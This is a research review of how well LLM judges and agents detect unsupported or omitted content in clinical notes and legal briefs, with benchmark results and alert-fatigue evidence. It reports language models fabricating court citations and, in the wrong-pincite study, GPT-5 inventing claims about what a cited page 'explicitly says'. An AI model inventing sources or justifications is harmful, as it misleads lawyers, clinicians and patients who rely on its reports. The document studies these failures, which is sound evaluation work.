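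1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and three model critics checked the list. On 27 consultations that the researchers had written themselves, the lists recovered 646 of 650 intended facts.
2. The researchers repaired the reference note until it agreed with the list. The result served as the clean note.
3. They made a flawed copy by removing one fact, adding a false statement or altering a true one.
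4. Models from different families checked every removal. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove all trace of a fact succeeded, mostly because the note still stated it elsewhere or no longer read naturally.

The finished set has 500 pairs of notes, 298 with an omission and 202 with added or altered content. Researchers used 495 of them for the main evaluation. They graded the severity of each omission and recorded whether a fragment or restatement of the omitted fact remained elsewhere in the note.

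The paired score is the share of pairs in which a judge scores the flawed note below its clean copy. Ties count as half, so random guessing would score about 0.5. In practice nobody has a clean copy, so the researchers also measured how often each judge flagged single notes.

### What ordinary judges caught

Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a GPT judge that read the whole transcript and note. The versions differed in whether the judge checked only for support or also for completeness, whether it gave a yes/no answer or a score, and whether it ran once or eight times.

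| Judge | Paired score, added or altered content | Paired score, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Support only, four versions | 0.88 to 0.94 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 1% to 10% | 2% to 9% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40% | 32% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42% | 32% |
| Support and completeness, score, once | 0.90 | 0.59 | 5% | 6% |
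| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8% | 7% |

The paired score near 0.5 in the first row is correct, because a judge that checks only for support should give the same score to a complete note and to one with a fact removed. The other four rows do show a failure, because their prompts asked whether anything important was missing. The yes/no versions flagged many notes with omissions but nearly as many clean ones, and the scoring versions flagged hardly any notes of either kind.

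Omissions are hard for a judge to detect because they leave no text to examine. The judge has to check whether each fact in the transcript appears in the note. If a note leaves out an allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, every sentence in it can still be true. Earlier work outside medicine found that models had trouble detecting omissions even when they could compare the original document with the edited one.

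The high scores on added and altered content also need careful reading, because a paired score of 0.94 doesn't mean that the judge catches 94% of errors in single notes. To compare with errors from outside the study, Fox and colleagues ran the last judge in the table on 300 texts from MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts in which physicians labelled the errors. The paired score was 0.83 and AUROC was 0.81. At the threshold where the judge wrongly flagged 10% of the correct texts, it caught 51.3% of the faulty ones.

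MEDEC has no source documents, so the judge had to recognise wrong statements from medical knowledge alone. The judge might do better with a transcript to check against, but natural errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. The result gives no reason to expect a low miss rate.

### Remedies that did not work

Changing the question, the answer format and the number of runs raised the paired score on omissions from 0.50 to 0.63, but no combination made the judge useful on single notes. Changing the wording helped little. Composo's own judge was told not to count omissions as errors, and deleting that instruction left the paired score at about 0.5. With an added instruction to report omissions, the judge flagged 26% of notes with omissions, up from 13%, but it still flagged 12% of clean notes.

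The researchers then used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. One rewritten prompt, for a checker that looked at facts one at a time, scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the 20 consultations GEPA used to choose it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new consultations.

These results apply to judges that couldn't reason at length. Fox and colleagues turned reasoning off and limited answers to 1,024 tokens to match the costs of everyday use. Allowing a high level of reasoning raised one ordinary judge's paired score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but raised the score of a judge with a carefully written prompt and eight worked examples only from 0.64 to 0.65.

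The choice of model also matters. With a prompt that asked for a score on support and completeness, a Gemini judge flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 4% of the clean ones, better than any of the eight GPT versions. Users can't turn off reasoning in Gemini's interface, so the comparison can't show whether the improvement came from a better model or more reasoning. It does show that judges that read a note in one pass aren't limited to near-chance results.

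### Listing the facts first

Two methods did better by listing the facts in the transcript and checking the note for each one. In the pipeline, one model lists the facts without seeing the note. A second step removes doubtful or duplicate facts and grades the rest by clinical importance. The judge then decides whether each remaining fact is in the note, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

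The other method uses a single prompt, which GEPA had produced in an early run. It tells the model to list the facts and check them before giving a score out of 10, and any score below 10 counts as a flag. The prompt had been no better than the others with reasoning turned off, because the model had no room to follow the instructions. With a high level of reasoning, it caught more omissions than the pipeline:

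| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Critical omissions flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Omissions flagged when the note restates the fact elsewhere | 0 of 57 | 4 of 57 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the user receives | The missing fact and its importance | A score |

Both methods miss most omissions, and which is preferable depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. Some clinicians wouldn't count the restated facts as omissions, because a reader who goes through the whole note can still find them, usually under another heading. But the single prompt caught only 53% of omissions even when no trace of the fact remained.

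Much of the pipeline's advantage comes from judging each fact separately. When an ordinary judge was given the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its paired score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Separate verdicts on a similar list reached 0.79. Averaging those verdicts loses much of the information, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. On a smaller set of notes, using the same verdicts and a 2.1% false-alarm rate for both methods, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, and the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

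The rule depends on what the model considers critical. Without seeing the model's grades, Fox graded ten of the facts that had triggered a flag and called only one critical. After reviewing the context and the model's grades, Fox raised that to six. All ten seemed clinically relevant, but the rule would catch fewer omissions under a stricter definition of "critical".

The benchmark may also favour the pipeline, because the researchers built the test notes from a list of facts in the transcript, the pipeline uses a similar list, and the same model made both. A simpler fact-listing method that used different prompts and a different model to make the list did about as well on the paired score, which suggests that the approach itself helps. In a separate check, Fox reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and an ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed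 with the pipeline every time. That result is encouraging, but the sample was small and Fox is one of the study's authors.

This kind of pipeline can't replace a groundedness detector. Its paired score on added and altered content was 0.66, lower than that of any of the eight ordinary judges, because a false statement doesn't remove any of the facts on the list. A hospital that wants to catch both kinds of error needs to check in both directions. The single prompt scored 0.98 on added and altered content, so one call can do both, at least when a clean copy is available for comparison.

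### From test notes to real notes

Fox and colleagues then ran three of the methods on 261 notes from the census. The panel had confirmed an omission in 87 of them and found no error in the other 174.

| Method | Test notes: omissions flagged | Test notes: clean notes flagged | Scribe notes: omissions flagged | Scribe notes: other notes flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
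| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| Single prompt with a new threshold | – | – | 32.2% | 5.2% |

With the original thresholds, the false-alarm rate rose eightfold for the pipeline and sevenfold for the single prompt on real notes. The clean test notes contained nearly every fact on the list, whereas real notes leave out many details that a clinician wouldn't need. The pipeline judged an average of 2.0 facts absent from each real note, compared with 1.1 on the benchmark. The single prompt gave a perfect 10 to more than 90% of the clean test notes but to only 56% of the real notes that the panel had cleared.

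Some of these "false alarms" are probably real omissions. The 174 notes had passed a panel that rejected nine candidates in ten, and under the lenient standard nearly every note in the census sample had something to correct. The actual false-alarm rates could therefore be much lower than 22% and 44%, but finding out how much lower would require relabelling the notes.

The higher detection rates may be misleading too. Each test note contained one error, but a scribe's note with a confirmed omission could contain others, and a judge that flagged the note because of an invented symptom would be counted as having found the omission. This would help explain why even the ordinary judge improved so much. The pipeline allows a partial check because it names the missing fact. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes and named the panel's confirmed omission in 34 of them, according to an automatic comparison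 of the wording.

With a new threshold, the single prompt still did slightly better than the ordinary judge. It flagged 28 of the 87 notes with omissions and 9 of the other 174, while the ordinary judge flagged 26 and 17. The researchers appear to have chosen the threshold on the same notes, which would make the result look better than it should. A hospital would probably need to set the threshold on some of its own notes and check it on others.

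### Why agreement studies disagree

Other clinical studies report anything from near-perfect agreement between judges and people to near-total failure. *ClinHallu* reports kappas of 0.785 to 0.831 on three hallucination labels. A judge that passed nearly everything would be unlikely to reach kappas that high, so they are better evidence than VeriFact's raw agreement. *MedCaseAgent* reports perfect agreement, but on 30 cases that all passed. A judge that never flags anything would have achieved the same result, so the test doesn't measure the miss rate. It also doesn't establish a low false-alarm rate, since a judge that wrongly flags 5% of sound cases would pass 30 in a row about a fifth of the time.

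*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst results, from tests of LLM judges on replies from mental-health chatbots. GPT-4o-mini missed 90.7% of the hallucinations, GPT-5 missed 84.6% and o3 missed 92.4%. GPT-5 and o3 still had raw agreement of about 94% because hallucinations were rare in the replies.

The judges saw only the user's message and the chatbot's reply, with no source to check. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot recommends an invented drug called "Anxiolyze-500", and a judge can catch the error only if it knows that no such drug exists. The task therefore tests medical knowledge and professional judgement, whereas a groundedness detector with a transcript checks claims against that transcript. "Omission" here also meant something a good reply should have included, such as a crisis hotline,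 rather than a fact missing from a record. GPT-4o-mini flagged 67% of the replies with such omissions, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 57% of the others.

The labels may also account for some of the misses. A reply counted as a hallucination only if three people agreed or a senior expert decided it was one, yet individual annotators had an average F1 of 0.54 against the final labels. Licensed mental-health providers scored 0.43, below the general public's 0.67. These averages cover only 55 of the 233 participants, after Hussain and colleagues removed everyone who scored below 0.2. A simple classifier that used features such as a reply's length and number of hedging words reached an F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.17 for GPT-4o-mini. Since such features predict the labels that well, the labels probably reflect more than whether a reply contains a false statement.

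*CLEXEVAL* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges would approve answers that clinicians had rated as failures. The answers came from models trying to diagnose rare diseases, and the judges received the full case, the scoring rubric and the correct diagnosis.

| Judge | Known failures approved |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 of 142 (48%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 80 of 141 (57%) |
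| Llama 3.1 8B | 126 of 142 (89%) |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model | 138 of 138 (100%) |

These judges were unreliable even when they had the right answer. In one case, the model's reasoning included signs of the correct diagnosis but its final answer named a different one, and automated judges gave it full marks. Medical training didn't make HuatuoGPT, which had also written some of the answers, a more reliable judge. The test included only failures, so it can't show whether a judge that approved fewer of them was more accurate or simply stricter. All four judges are also small by current standards, and a diagnosis is harder to grade than whether a transcript contains a statement.

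These studies differ in too many ways for their headline figures to show which difference matters most, so comparisons within a single study are more informative. When Fox and colleagues changed only the review instruction, the share of candidates upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, a larger change than any they got from switching models. In the companion benchmark, the same judge scored 0.94 on added and altered content but 0.63 on omissions, so the type of error can matter more than the prompt. VeriFact's agreement on single-fact claims fell by about ten points when the text contained information that the record lacked, even though the judge was the same and the researchers had merged two labels to make the task easier.

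The choice of model matters most when the task requires knowledge or reasoning that the source doesn't supply. A newer model may well catch more invented drugs or missed diagnoses, but it can't resolve disagreements between clinicians about what belongs in a note. For a hospital choosing a detector, the most relevant evidence is a study that uses the same kind of source and definition of an error as the hospital does, and that reports misses and false alarms separately. VeriFact comes closest to matching a hospital's sources, but its main figure combines misses and false alarms.

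## Legal research and drafting

Legal briefs support their statements about the law with citations to earlier court opinions. In the citation "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)", the opinion begins on page 762 of volume 997 of a reporter (a printed series of opinions), and the relevant passage is on page 767, which lawyers call the pincite. The parentheses contain the court and the year. Few other kinds of text identify their sources this precisely, so legal drafts might seem easy for a groundedness detector to check.

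Language models sometimes invent citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, counted more than 1,000 court filings that contained fabricated ones. A search of a complete case database would catch most of these. It's harder to catch a citation to a real case that doesn't support the statement, because someone has to read the opinion.

### What support means in law

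A case cited in a legal filing must exist, and any words the lawyer quotes must appear on the cited page. The passage must also support the lawyer's statement of the law, and that law must apply in the court hearing the matter and be in force on the filing date. A detector that receives only the statement and the cited page can check the quotation and whether the passage supports the statement, but not whether the rule applies in that court or is still in force.

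Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, call the full set of conditions "legal warrant". In their main example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A chatbot says yes and cites the rule that sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. The rule is real and on the right subject, but a neighbouring provision gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. This mistake would only rush the user, but someone told they had 60 days when the limit was 30 could miss the deadline and lose the chance to appeal.

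A legal answer can match its cited source and still be out of date. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested Lexis+ AI, a research tool from the publisher LexisNexis. The tool gave the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current abortion law, citing a later case that describes the standard and that no court has overturned. But the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022. A groundedness detector could correctly find the standard in the later case and pass the answer. To catch the error, it would also need a citator, a service that records how later courts have treated each case.

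A source can also support only part of a claim. In *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026), a summary of sworn testimony values a life insurance policy at $10 million. The cited passage gives the amount but doesn't specify life insurance. The prototype's judge rated the citation accurate but insufficient, whereas a detector with only two labels would have to pass or flag the whole claim.

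Taranukhin and Shwartz propose seven labels, including partial support and "inferential" support, where the claim follows from the source through a definition or another legal rule. They expect automated judges to accept sources that are merely on topic, overlook exceptions, and sometimes reject valid legal inferences by reading too strictly. Their trial used 42 pairs of claims and sources from answers they wrote themselves, so it can't show how common these mistakes are.

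### LePhantomCite: finding planted errors in briefs

LePhantomCite, the benchmark that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson built at Princeton, has 1,300 excerpts. The researchers took 1,000 of these from briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and planted errors in half of the 1,000. The other 300 are language models' statements of what a case decided. The researchers checked these by hand and found 42 correct.

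The detectors had to pick out the wrong passages in each excerpt. They worked as agents, which means that they could look up citations in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, read the opinions and search the web. This table gives the share of each type of error that three of the agents found:

| Error | Example | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
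| Case doesn't exist | The citation names an invented reporter | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and citation don't match | "Cinel v. Connick" becomes "Boone v. Vinson" | 100% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Misquotation | "carve-outs" becomes "exclusions" | 95.2% | 78.6% | 71.7% |
| Misstated content | A power under a District of Columbia statute becomes a power under the Eighth Amendment | 83.2% | 60.3% | 66.4% |
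| Wrong pincite | Page 514 becomes page 511 | 52.8% | 18.9% | 3.6% |

The misquotations show how legal checking differs from ordinary groundedness checking. The researchers created them by replacing one or two words with synonyms that kept the meaning. A detector that checks only meaning should pass them, but a lawyer can't put the altered words in quotation marks.

Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, and 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 62.8%, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. Based on counts calculated from the published rates, the test set had 314 errors; GPT-5 found about 265 and raised about 385 false alarms, while Claude Code found about 197 and raised about 62. The two agents used different prompts and different software around the model, so the comparison doesn't show which model is the better checker.

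GPT-5 did much worse without search tools, finding only 58.2% of the errors with a precision of 36.9%. As an agent, it missed 49 errors, 18 because it ran out of its 30 permitted steps and 15 because of failures such as stopping early or returning output in the wrong format. Many of the misses were therefore not mistakes of legal judgement, and allowing more steps might prevent some of them. But a full brief would give the agent much more work, since the excerpts had a median of only two citations and the longest brief in the collection has more than 1,000.

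About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain an error, far more than in most drafts. In a separate experiment, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson had eight generations of ChatGPT models write legal documents. GPT-5.1 got 6.57% of its citations wrong, counting only cases that didn't exist or didn't match their names. At that rate, 1,000 citations would include about 66 errors. If the agents' error rates were the same as on LePhantomCite, GPT-5 would find about 56 of those errors and raise about 350 false alarms, so only about one flag in seven would be right. Claude Code would find about 41 and raise nearly 60 false alarms.

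The labels have weaknesses too. The researchers planted wrong pincites by choosing an earlier page of the same opinion, which might also support the statement. They also assumed at first that the original briefs were free of errors. When they reviewed some of GPT-5's false alarms, they found 17 real mistakes in the briefs that experienced lawyers had missed, such as "587 U.S. 460" for "567 U.S. 460", and changed the labels. Because this review covered only false alarms, it could raise GPT-5's precision but not lower it.

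### How gaps in free databases cause false alarms

An agent that can't find a case has to decide whether the case is invented or just missing from the database. CourtListener failed to find about one in ten of the distinct citations in the original briefs. Most of these used citation numbers from Westlaw or Lexis, the two main commercial databases, which CourtListener often can't match to an opinion even when it has the text.

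The test set contains 132 correct citations of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of them, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude Code flagged 14. The weaker agents seem to have treated a failed search as proof that the case was fake.

GPT-5 often searched beyond CourtListener. When it couldn't find "2006 WL 644442" there, it found a federal court document on the web that cited the same case, and accepted the citation. Claude Code tended to search for the text of the opinion instead, which can confirm that the case exists but doesn't check the Westlaw number.

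Missing cases explain only some of the false alarms. GPT-5's 33 flags on missing cases are a small share of its roughly 385 false alarms, although one missing case could cause several flags if the excerpt also quotes it. For Claude Code, missing cases could account for nearly a quarter of the false alarms.

Database gaps can also cause misses. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, because the official numbering comes from commercial publishers. GPT-5 found two quoted phrases in one such opinion but couldn't tell which page they were on, so it left the pincite unresolved and didn't flag it. That was sensible, since the pincite was correct, but the same policy lets wrong pincites through and may be why Claude Code caught almost none of them.

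A detector for legal drafts therefore needs a third verdict, "could not check", so that a person can look up those citations. How often it would need this verdict depends on the country as well as the detector. In Canada, the free public database CanLII has nearly all court decisions since 2001. In the United States, someone without a commercial subscription will have more citations that neither they nor their detector can verify.

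### When the detector has the right page

Detectors can miss wrong pincites even when they have access to the source. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave models the text of the cited page and tested them on real citations from court opinions and legal briefs. Verma left some citations unchanged and altered others to point to a different case or to a different page of the same case.

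All 14 model configurations caught at least 93% of the citations to an unrelated case. They did much worse when only the page was wrong:

| Model | Opinions: wrong pages caught | Opinions: valid citations flagged | Briefs: wrong pages caught | Briefs: valid citations flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
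| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |

No configuration caught more than 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions. Newer models may do better, but larger or newer models didn't always do better in this test. For example, GPT-5.4 without reasoning caught fewer wrong pages than GPT-5.

The models often accepted a page because it concerned the right dispute. In one example, an opinion quotes a case about a Donald Trump casino for the principle that courts must read statements in context. Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which describes competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and reported that page 371 "explicitly says" something about context that doesn't appear there. GPT-5 invented a justification like this in about two-thirds of its misses, and a lawyer who reads only the explanation would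 probably believe it.

An ordinary text search could have caught many of these misses without a better model. Most of the wrong-page examples included a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the page. The search would need to allow for the brackets and omissions that lawyers use when they quote.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on topic. On court opinions, GPT-5 then caught 68.8% of the wrong pages, up from 55.5%, but also flagged 16.9% of the valid citations, up from 11.6%. Verma concludes that the prompt made models more suspicious without making them more selective. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false-alarm rate tripled to 36.4%, but not Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages and flagged only one point more of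 the valid citations.

### PARCEL: contradicted and absent claims

Lawyers often add a short note after a citation to explain what the case decided, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) uses these notes as the claims to check. Its benchmark, PARCEL, contains 3,396 notes based on 85 decisions of New York's highest court.

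A language model wrote 849 supported notes and then unsupported versions of them. Some of these versions contradict the decision, for example by changing "affirmed" to "reversed". Others add something the decision doesn't contain, such as a precedent. The detectors received the whole decision and labelled each note as supported, refuted or not found.

Accuracy ranged from 81% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Gemini 3 Flash. The same Gemini model had collected the real notes that served as examples and seems to have written the claims as well, which may have helped it. Accuracy also conceals a large difference between the two kinds of unsupported claim. The first two columns of figures below give the published miss rates for each kind. The last two combine them with the weighted-average formula for error rates, once for PARCEL's own mix and once for a mix with nine absent claims to every contradicted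 one:

| Detector | Contradicted claims accepted | Absent claims accepted | Miss rate at 2:1, as in PARCEL | Miss rate at 1:9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.37% | 3.67% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.18% | 9.55% | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.41% | 8.25% | 4.4% | 7.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 6.73% | 13.43% | 9.0% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.42% | 48.76% | 19.2% | 44.3% |

Llama's miss rate is (2 × 4.42% + 48.76%) / 3 ≈ 19.2% at PARCEL's mix and more than double that at the other mix, 0.1 × 4.42% + 0.9 × 48.76% ≈ 44.3%. GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 also swap ranks between the two mixes.

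Nobody knows how the errors in real legal drafts divide between claims that are absent from the source and claims that contradict it, and the mix probably varies between drafting tools. A tool that embellishes its case summaries will produce mostly absent claims, and one that confuses which party won will produce more contradictions. A firm should therefore ask for a detector's miss rate on each kind separately.

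Among the contradicted claims, the detectors were least accurate on notes that credited the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge, or the reverse. Their accuracy on these averaged 86%, compared with 97% on notes that changed the conditions of a rule. A dissent appears in the same document as the ruling but has no force as law, so finding a matching passage isn't enough to show that a note describes the ruling correctly.

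### The "leaving the scene" example

A lawyer might accept some of PARCEL's "unsupported" claims. One note describes an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision says only that the defendant violated Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600 (2) (a), the New York statute on that offence. Demir and Canbaz label the claim as not found, but the detectors often called it supported.

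Demir and Canbaz blame this on the models using their own legal knowledge instead of the text. The criticism is fair if the decision is the only permitted source, but a lawyer who knows the statute, or looks it up, would probably say that the decision supports the note. Taranukhin and Shwartz might call this inferential support. Whether the note counts as supported depends on what background knowledge a reader may use, as with the claim about the Spanish ñ in the audit of general benchmarks.

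They found this pattern among the 27 claims that at least six of the seven models got wrong. That is too few claims to explain why Llama accepted nearly half of the absent ones. But they could affect how the best models rank, because Gemini 3 Flash made only about 100 mistakes in the whole benchmark. A firm that tests a detector should decide beforehand whether the statutes a decision cites count as part of the source, and if they do, give the detector their text.

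### How well detectors agree with lawyers

LePhantomCite and PARCEL both measure whether a detector can find errors that researchers or models constructed, not whether it agrees with lawyers. Demir and Canbaz report no check of their labels by lawyers. For LePhantomCite, a second expert reviewed 40 of the labels for misstated content and agreed with 95% of them.

Verma had three legal analysts with litigation experience label 23 citations from each dataset without seeing the intended answers. On average, they agreed with the constructed labels on 88% of the citations from court opinions and 84% of those from briefs. The best models missed about 17% of the wrong pages in briefs. If the labels for wrong pages are as doubtful as the rest, many of these misses could be cases where the new page also supported the statement. Every configuration missed at least 39% of the wrong pages in court opinions,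 which is too many for doubtful labels to explain.

The three analysts' agreement with one another was measured on only ten citations from each dataset. They were unanimous on eight of the ten from briefs. A version of kappa for several raters was nevertheless −0.07, because nearly all their labels fell into the same category. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to such imbalance, was 0.85.

Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems*, came closer to using lawyers' labels. They worked at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. They started with answers that GPT-4 had written from retrieved legal documents and that legal professionals had confirmed were grounded. GPT-4o then made small changes to produce ungrounded versions. In one, a party's duty to preserve evidence ends when the party "files a motion to dismiss" instead of when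 it no longer expects litigation.

The best detector used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract claims from the answer and the sources, then compare them. It reached a balanced accuracy of about 77% on the test set, while a single prompt to GPT-4o reached 76% in less than a tenth of the time. Several methods that compared individual sentences scored close to chance.

Lawyers had checked only the original answers, so only the detectors' false alarms show disagreement with lawyers. A miss means that a detector accepted an answer that GPT-4o had been instructed to alter. GPT-4o was told to keep most of the meaning, so some of the altered answers may still have been grounded. The published averages combine the two kinds of error, so readers can't separate out the part that lawyers checked.

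Magesh and colleagues put 202 legal questions to commercial research tools and assessed every answer by hand. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. These rates include false statements as well as citations that don't support a claim, so they don't measure unsupported claims alone. They are also out of date, because the researchers tested the tools as they were in May 2024, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

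The preprint *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) reports that a second labeller, who classed answers as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated, agreed with the original labels on 85.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.77. Even careful legal readers with a detailed rubric therefore disagreed on about one answer in seven. The researchers chose not to let AI tools check themselves, so the study doesn't show how closely a detector would have matched the human labels.

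Several studies from 2026 do compare language-model judges with people on legal text, but they measure other qualities besides groundedness:

- *AppellateGen* (2026) had four legal experts review generated appeal judgments in 50 cases. For consistency with the facts, the quality closest to groundedness, the correlation between the judge and the experts was only 0.453. For consistency with the real verdict it was 0.770.
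- *LP-Eval* (2026) had two experts rate short statements of law drawn from cases. GPT-OSS agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other, with an AC1 of 0.91 and 0.93 against 0.94. But the experts rated statements from well-established and recent cases differently, and GPT-OSS showed no significant difference. Two other models gave every statement the top score.
- *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports 88.3% agreement on whether answers about statutes were correct. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted and accepted 3% of those they rejected. The human raters were two of the paper's authors, who compared each answer with an official one, so the task needed little legal judgement.
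- *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found mostly fair agreement, with a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4, on whether selected passages justified the outcome of a human rights case. The comparison used one expert and 30 documents.

Agreement was highest where the judge had an official answer to compare with or where most texts were probably good. It was lower where the judge had to decide whether a text got the facts of a case right or whether a passage justified a result. These last two tasks are closer to what a groundedness detector does.

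In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges and three human annotators scored legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model judges' scores for individual cases were consistent with one another but not with the human consensus. However, the model judges and the annotators ranked the three experimental settings in the same order, much as GPT-4o and the TREC assessors ranked whole systems similarly.

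## What missed errors and false alarms cost, and where to set the threshold

A missed error stays in the record or the filing, and someone may act on it. A false alarm takes up a reviewer's time, and reviewers learn to ignore a detector that raises false alarms often. The best threshold depends on how common errors are and on how the harm from a missed error compares with the harm from a false alarm.

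### Who pays for a missed error

In June 2025 a New York lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. He said he had put it through three rounds of checking by AI programs, and admitted that he hadn't fully checked the citations himself. He told another lawyer in the case that his tools "did not flag the inaccuracies". In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd. v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla entered a default judgment against his client, who therefore lost without a ruling on the merits.

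The client's remaining remedy is presumably a malpractice suit, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026). In what appears to be the same case, the judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

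This is an extreme outcome. Failla imposed it because Feldman kept filing false citations after warnings, and she disbelieved much of his account. A database kept by the law lecturer Damien Charlotin, which listed 1,398 court decisions involving AI hallucinations in May 2026, gives a better idea of the range of outcomes. Many of the recent decisions ended in a warning, one in a $17,200 penalty, and one in a prosecutor's six-month suspension from appearing before Georgia's Supreme Court. The database covers only errors that someone caught, and Liu and colleagues note in their study of legal citations that catching them often falls to opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges.

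A missed error in a clinical note harms the patient most. If the note omits a drug allergy, a clinician who relies on it may prescribe that drug.

### What false alarms do to reviewers

Hospitals have used automatic prescription warnings for decades. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) examined all 101,492 drug-allergy alerts at an Alabama hospital in 2023. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them, including 98.5% of those about potentially life-threatening reactions. Physicians told the researchers informally that they expect false alerts and dismiss them by picking a meaningless reason, such as the default.

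*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* stresses that overriding an alert isn't necessarily a mistake. In 70% of the Alabama alerts, the patient had received the same drug before, and many of these patients had probably tolerated it. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that only 28 of 382 medication alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, though the researchers had deliberately chosen drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode. Clinicians who dismiss nearly every alert may also dismiss the few that matter.

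Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used records from 112 primary care clinicians to test whether this behaviour arises because clinicians get too many alerts at once or because they get used to an alert over time. The evidence favoured the first explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeated reminders. Their responses to newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the following months.

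The study compared clinicians but didn't experimentally vary how many reminders they received, so other differences between the clinicians or their patients could explain part of the pattern. None of this research concerns groundedness flags, but it suggests that a detector should merge flags that stem from the same misread passage, and that a team can't make up for poor precision by asking reviewers to try harder. One hospital withdrew an alert system after finding that 92% of its alerts were clinically insignificant, according to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*. The redesigned system produced 75% fewer alerts.

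### What a flag means when errors are rare

If 20 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, a detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity catches 16 of them and misses 4. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 980 supported claims, or 98 false alarms. Only 16 of its 114 flags, about 14%, are correct.

If *p* is the prevalence, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is:

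precision = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

The same detector gives very different results as prevalence changes:

| Unsupported claims | Flags that are right | Passed claims that are unsupported |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 77% | 8.7% |

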